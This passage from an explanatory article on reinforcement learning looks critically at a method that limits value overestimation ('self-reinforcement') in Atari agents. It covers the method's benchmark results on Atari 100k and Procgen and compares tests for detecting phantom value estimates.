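Chen and colleagues tested self-reinforcement by changing the targets, which gives better evidence than a correlation. When a transition has a positive reward, their rule prevents the target from using the same action again. On Alien, agents with this rule scored clearly higher than agents without it. On Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, the difference was small, and agents without the rule sometimes did slightly better. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to Alien's frequent rewards and suggest that where rewards are rare, some self-reinforcement may help by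 strengthening a weak signal. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on four games.

Even the improvement on Alien doesn't establish the cause. Removing one action from a maximum can only lower the target or leave it unchanged, so the rule reduces overestimation from any source. Forbidding a randomly chosen action instead would help separate the two effects.

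### Controlled bootstrapping

The rule is one part of a method Chen and colleagues call controlled bootstrapping. The second part is a form of double estimator with 16 networks. It may not stop the trap, because networks with the same design and data are likely to favor the same repeated action. The third part caps the targets at the largest discounted return along a path the agent takes when it follows its highest estimates.

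Forbidding a repeated action can make value estimates too low. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. At γ = 0.99, a is worth 100. Under the rule, the target for a is computed as if the agent takes b next, so a's value settles at 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. If b instead ends the episode, the estimate falls to 1. The rule therefore suits games in which rewards seldom come on consecutive steps, but it can be badly wrong in tasks that reward steady repetition.

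The full method also averages predictions over the 16 networks and resets layers in which a few weights have become unusually large. Chen and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, its median score was 1.045, compared with 0.917 for BBF, the strongest rival. Its average over the middle half of the scores was 1.070, compared with 1.045 for BBF, but BBF had the higher overall mean, 2.247 against 1.799. The new method beat the human reference in 14 games and BBF did so in 12.

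On Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels that the agent hasn't seen, the method averaged 0.40 on a normalized scale and PPO averaged 0.33. The method scored far higher than PPO in BigFish and StarPilot, which reward the agent often, and lower in Maze and Chaser. These comparisons show that the whole method is competitive, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from breaking the trap.

### A real source with an invented size

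In the task without rewards, the false values came from the network's random starting weights, and self-excitation enlarged them. In the trap, the estimate of 100 comes from a real reward of 1, and only the amount is wrong. A provenance record that listed only sources would not reveal this error, because every part of the estimate traces back to a reward the agent received.

Yau and colleagues' belief map, which stores how often the agent expects to take each action, would contain more information. If it had the same error as the value, its expected count for the rewarded action would be 100 instead of 1. Someone who knew that the game gives the reward only once could recognize the mistake, but the agent could not, because it would have learned the false count from the same kind of target as the false value.

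Two of the earlier tests for phantom value also give opposite results for the trap and self-excitation. Setting all rewards to zero removes the trap, but self-excitation can continue, as it did in the task that ended at step 605. Checking whether an estimate exceeds R/(1 − γ) eventually detects self-excitation but misses the trap, whose highest possible value is that limit. To detect both, a tester has to let the agent act and compare the estimate with the rewards that follow.
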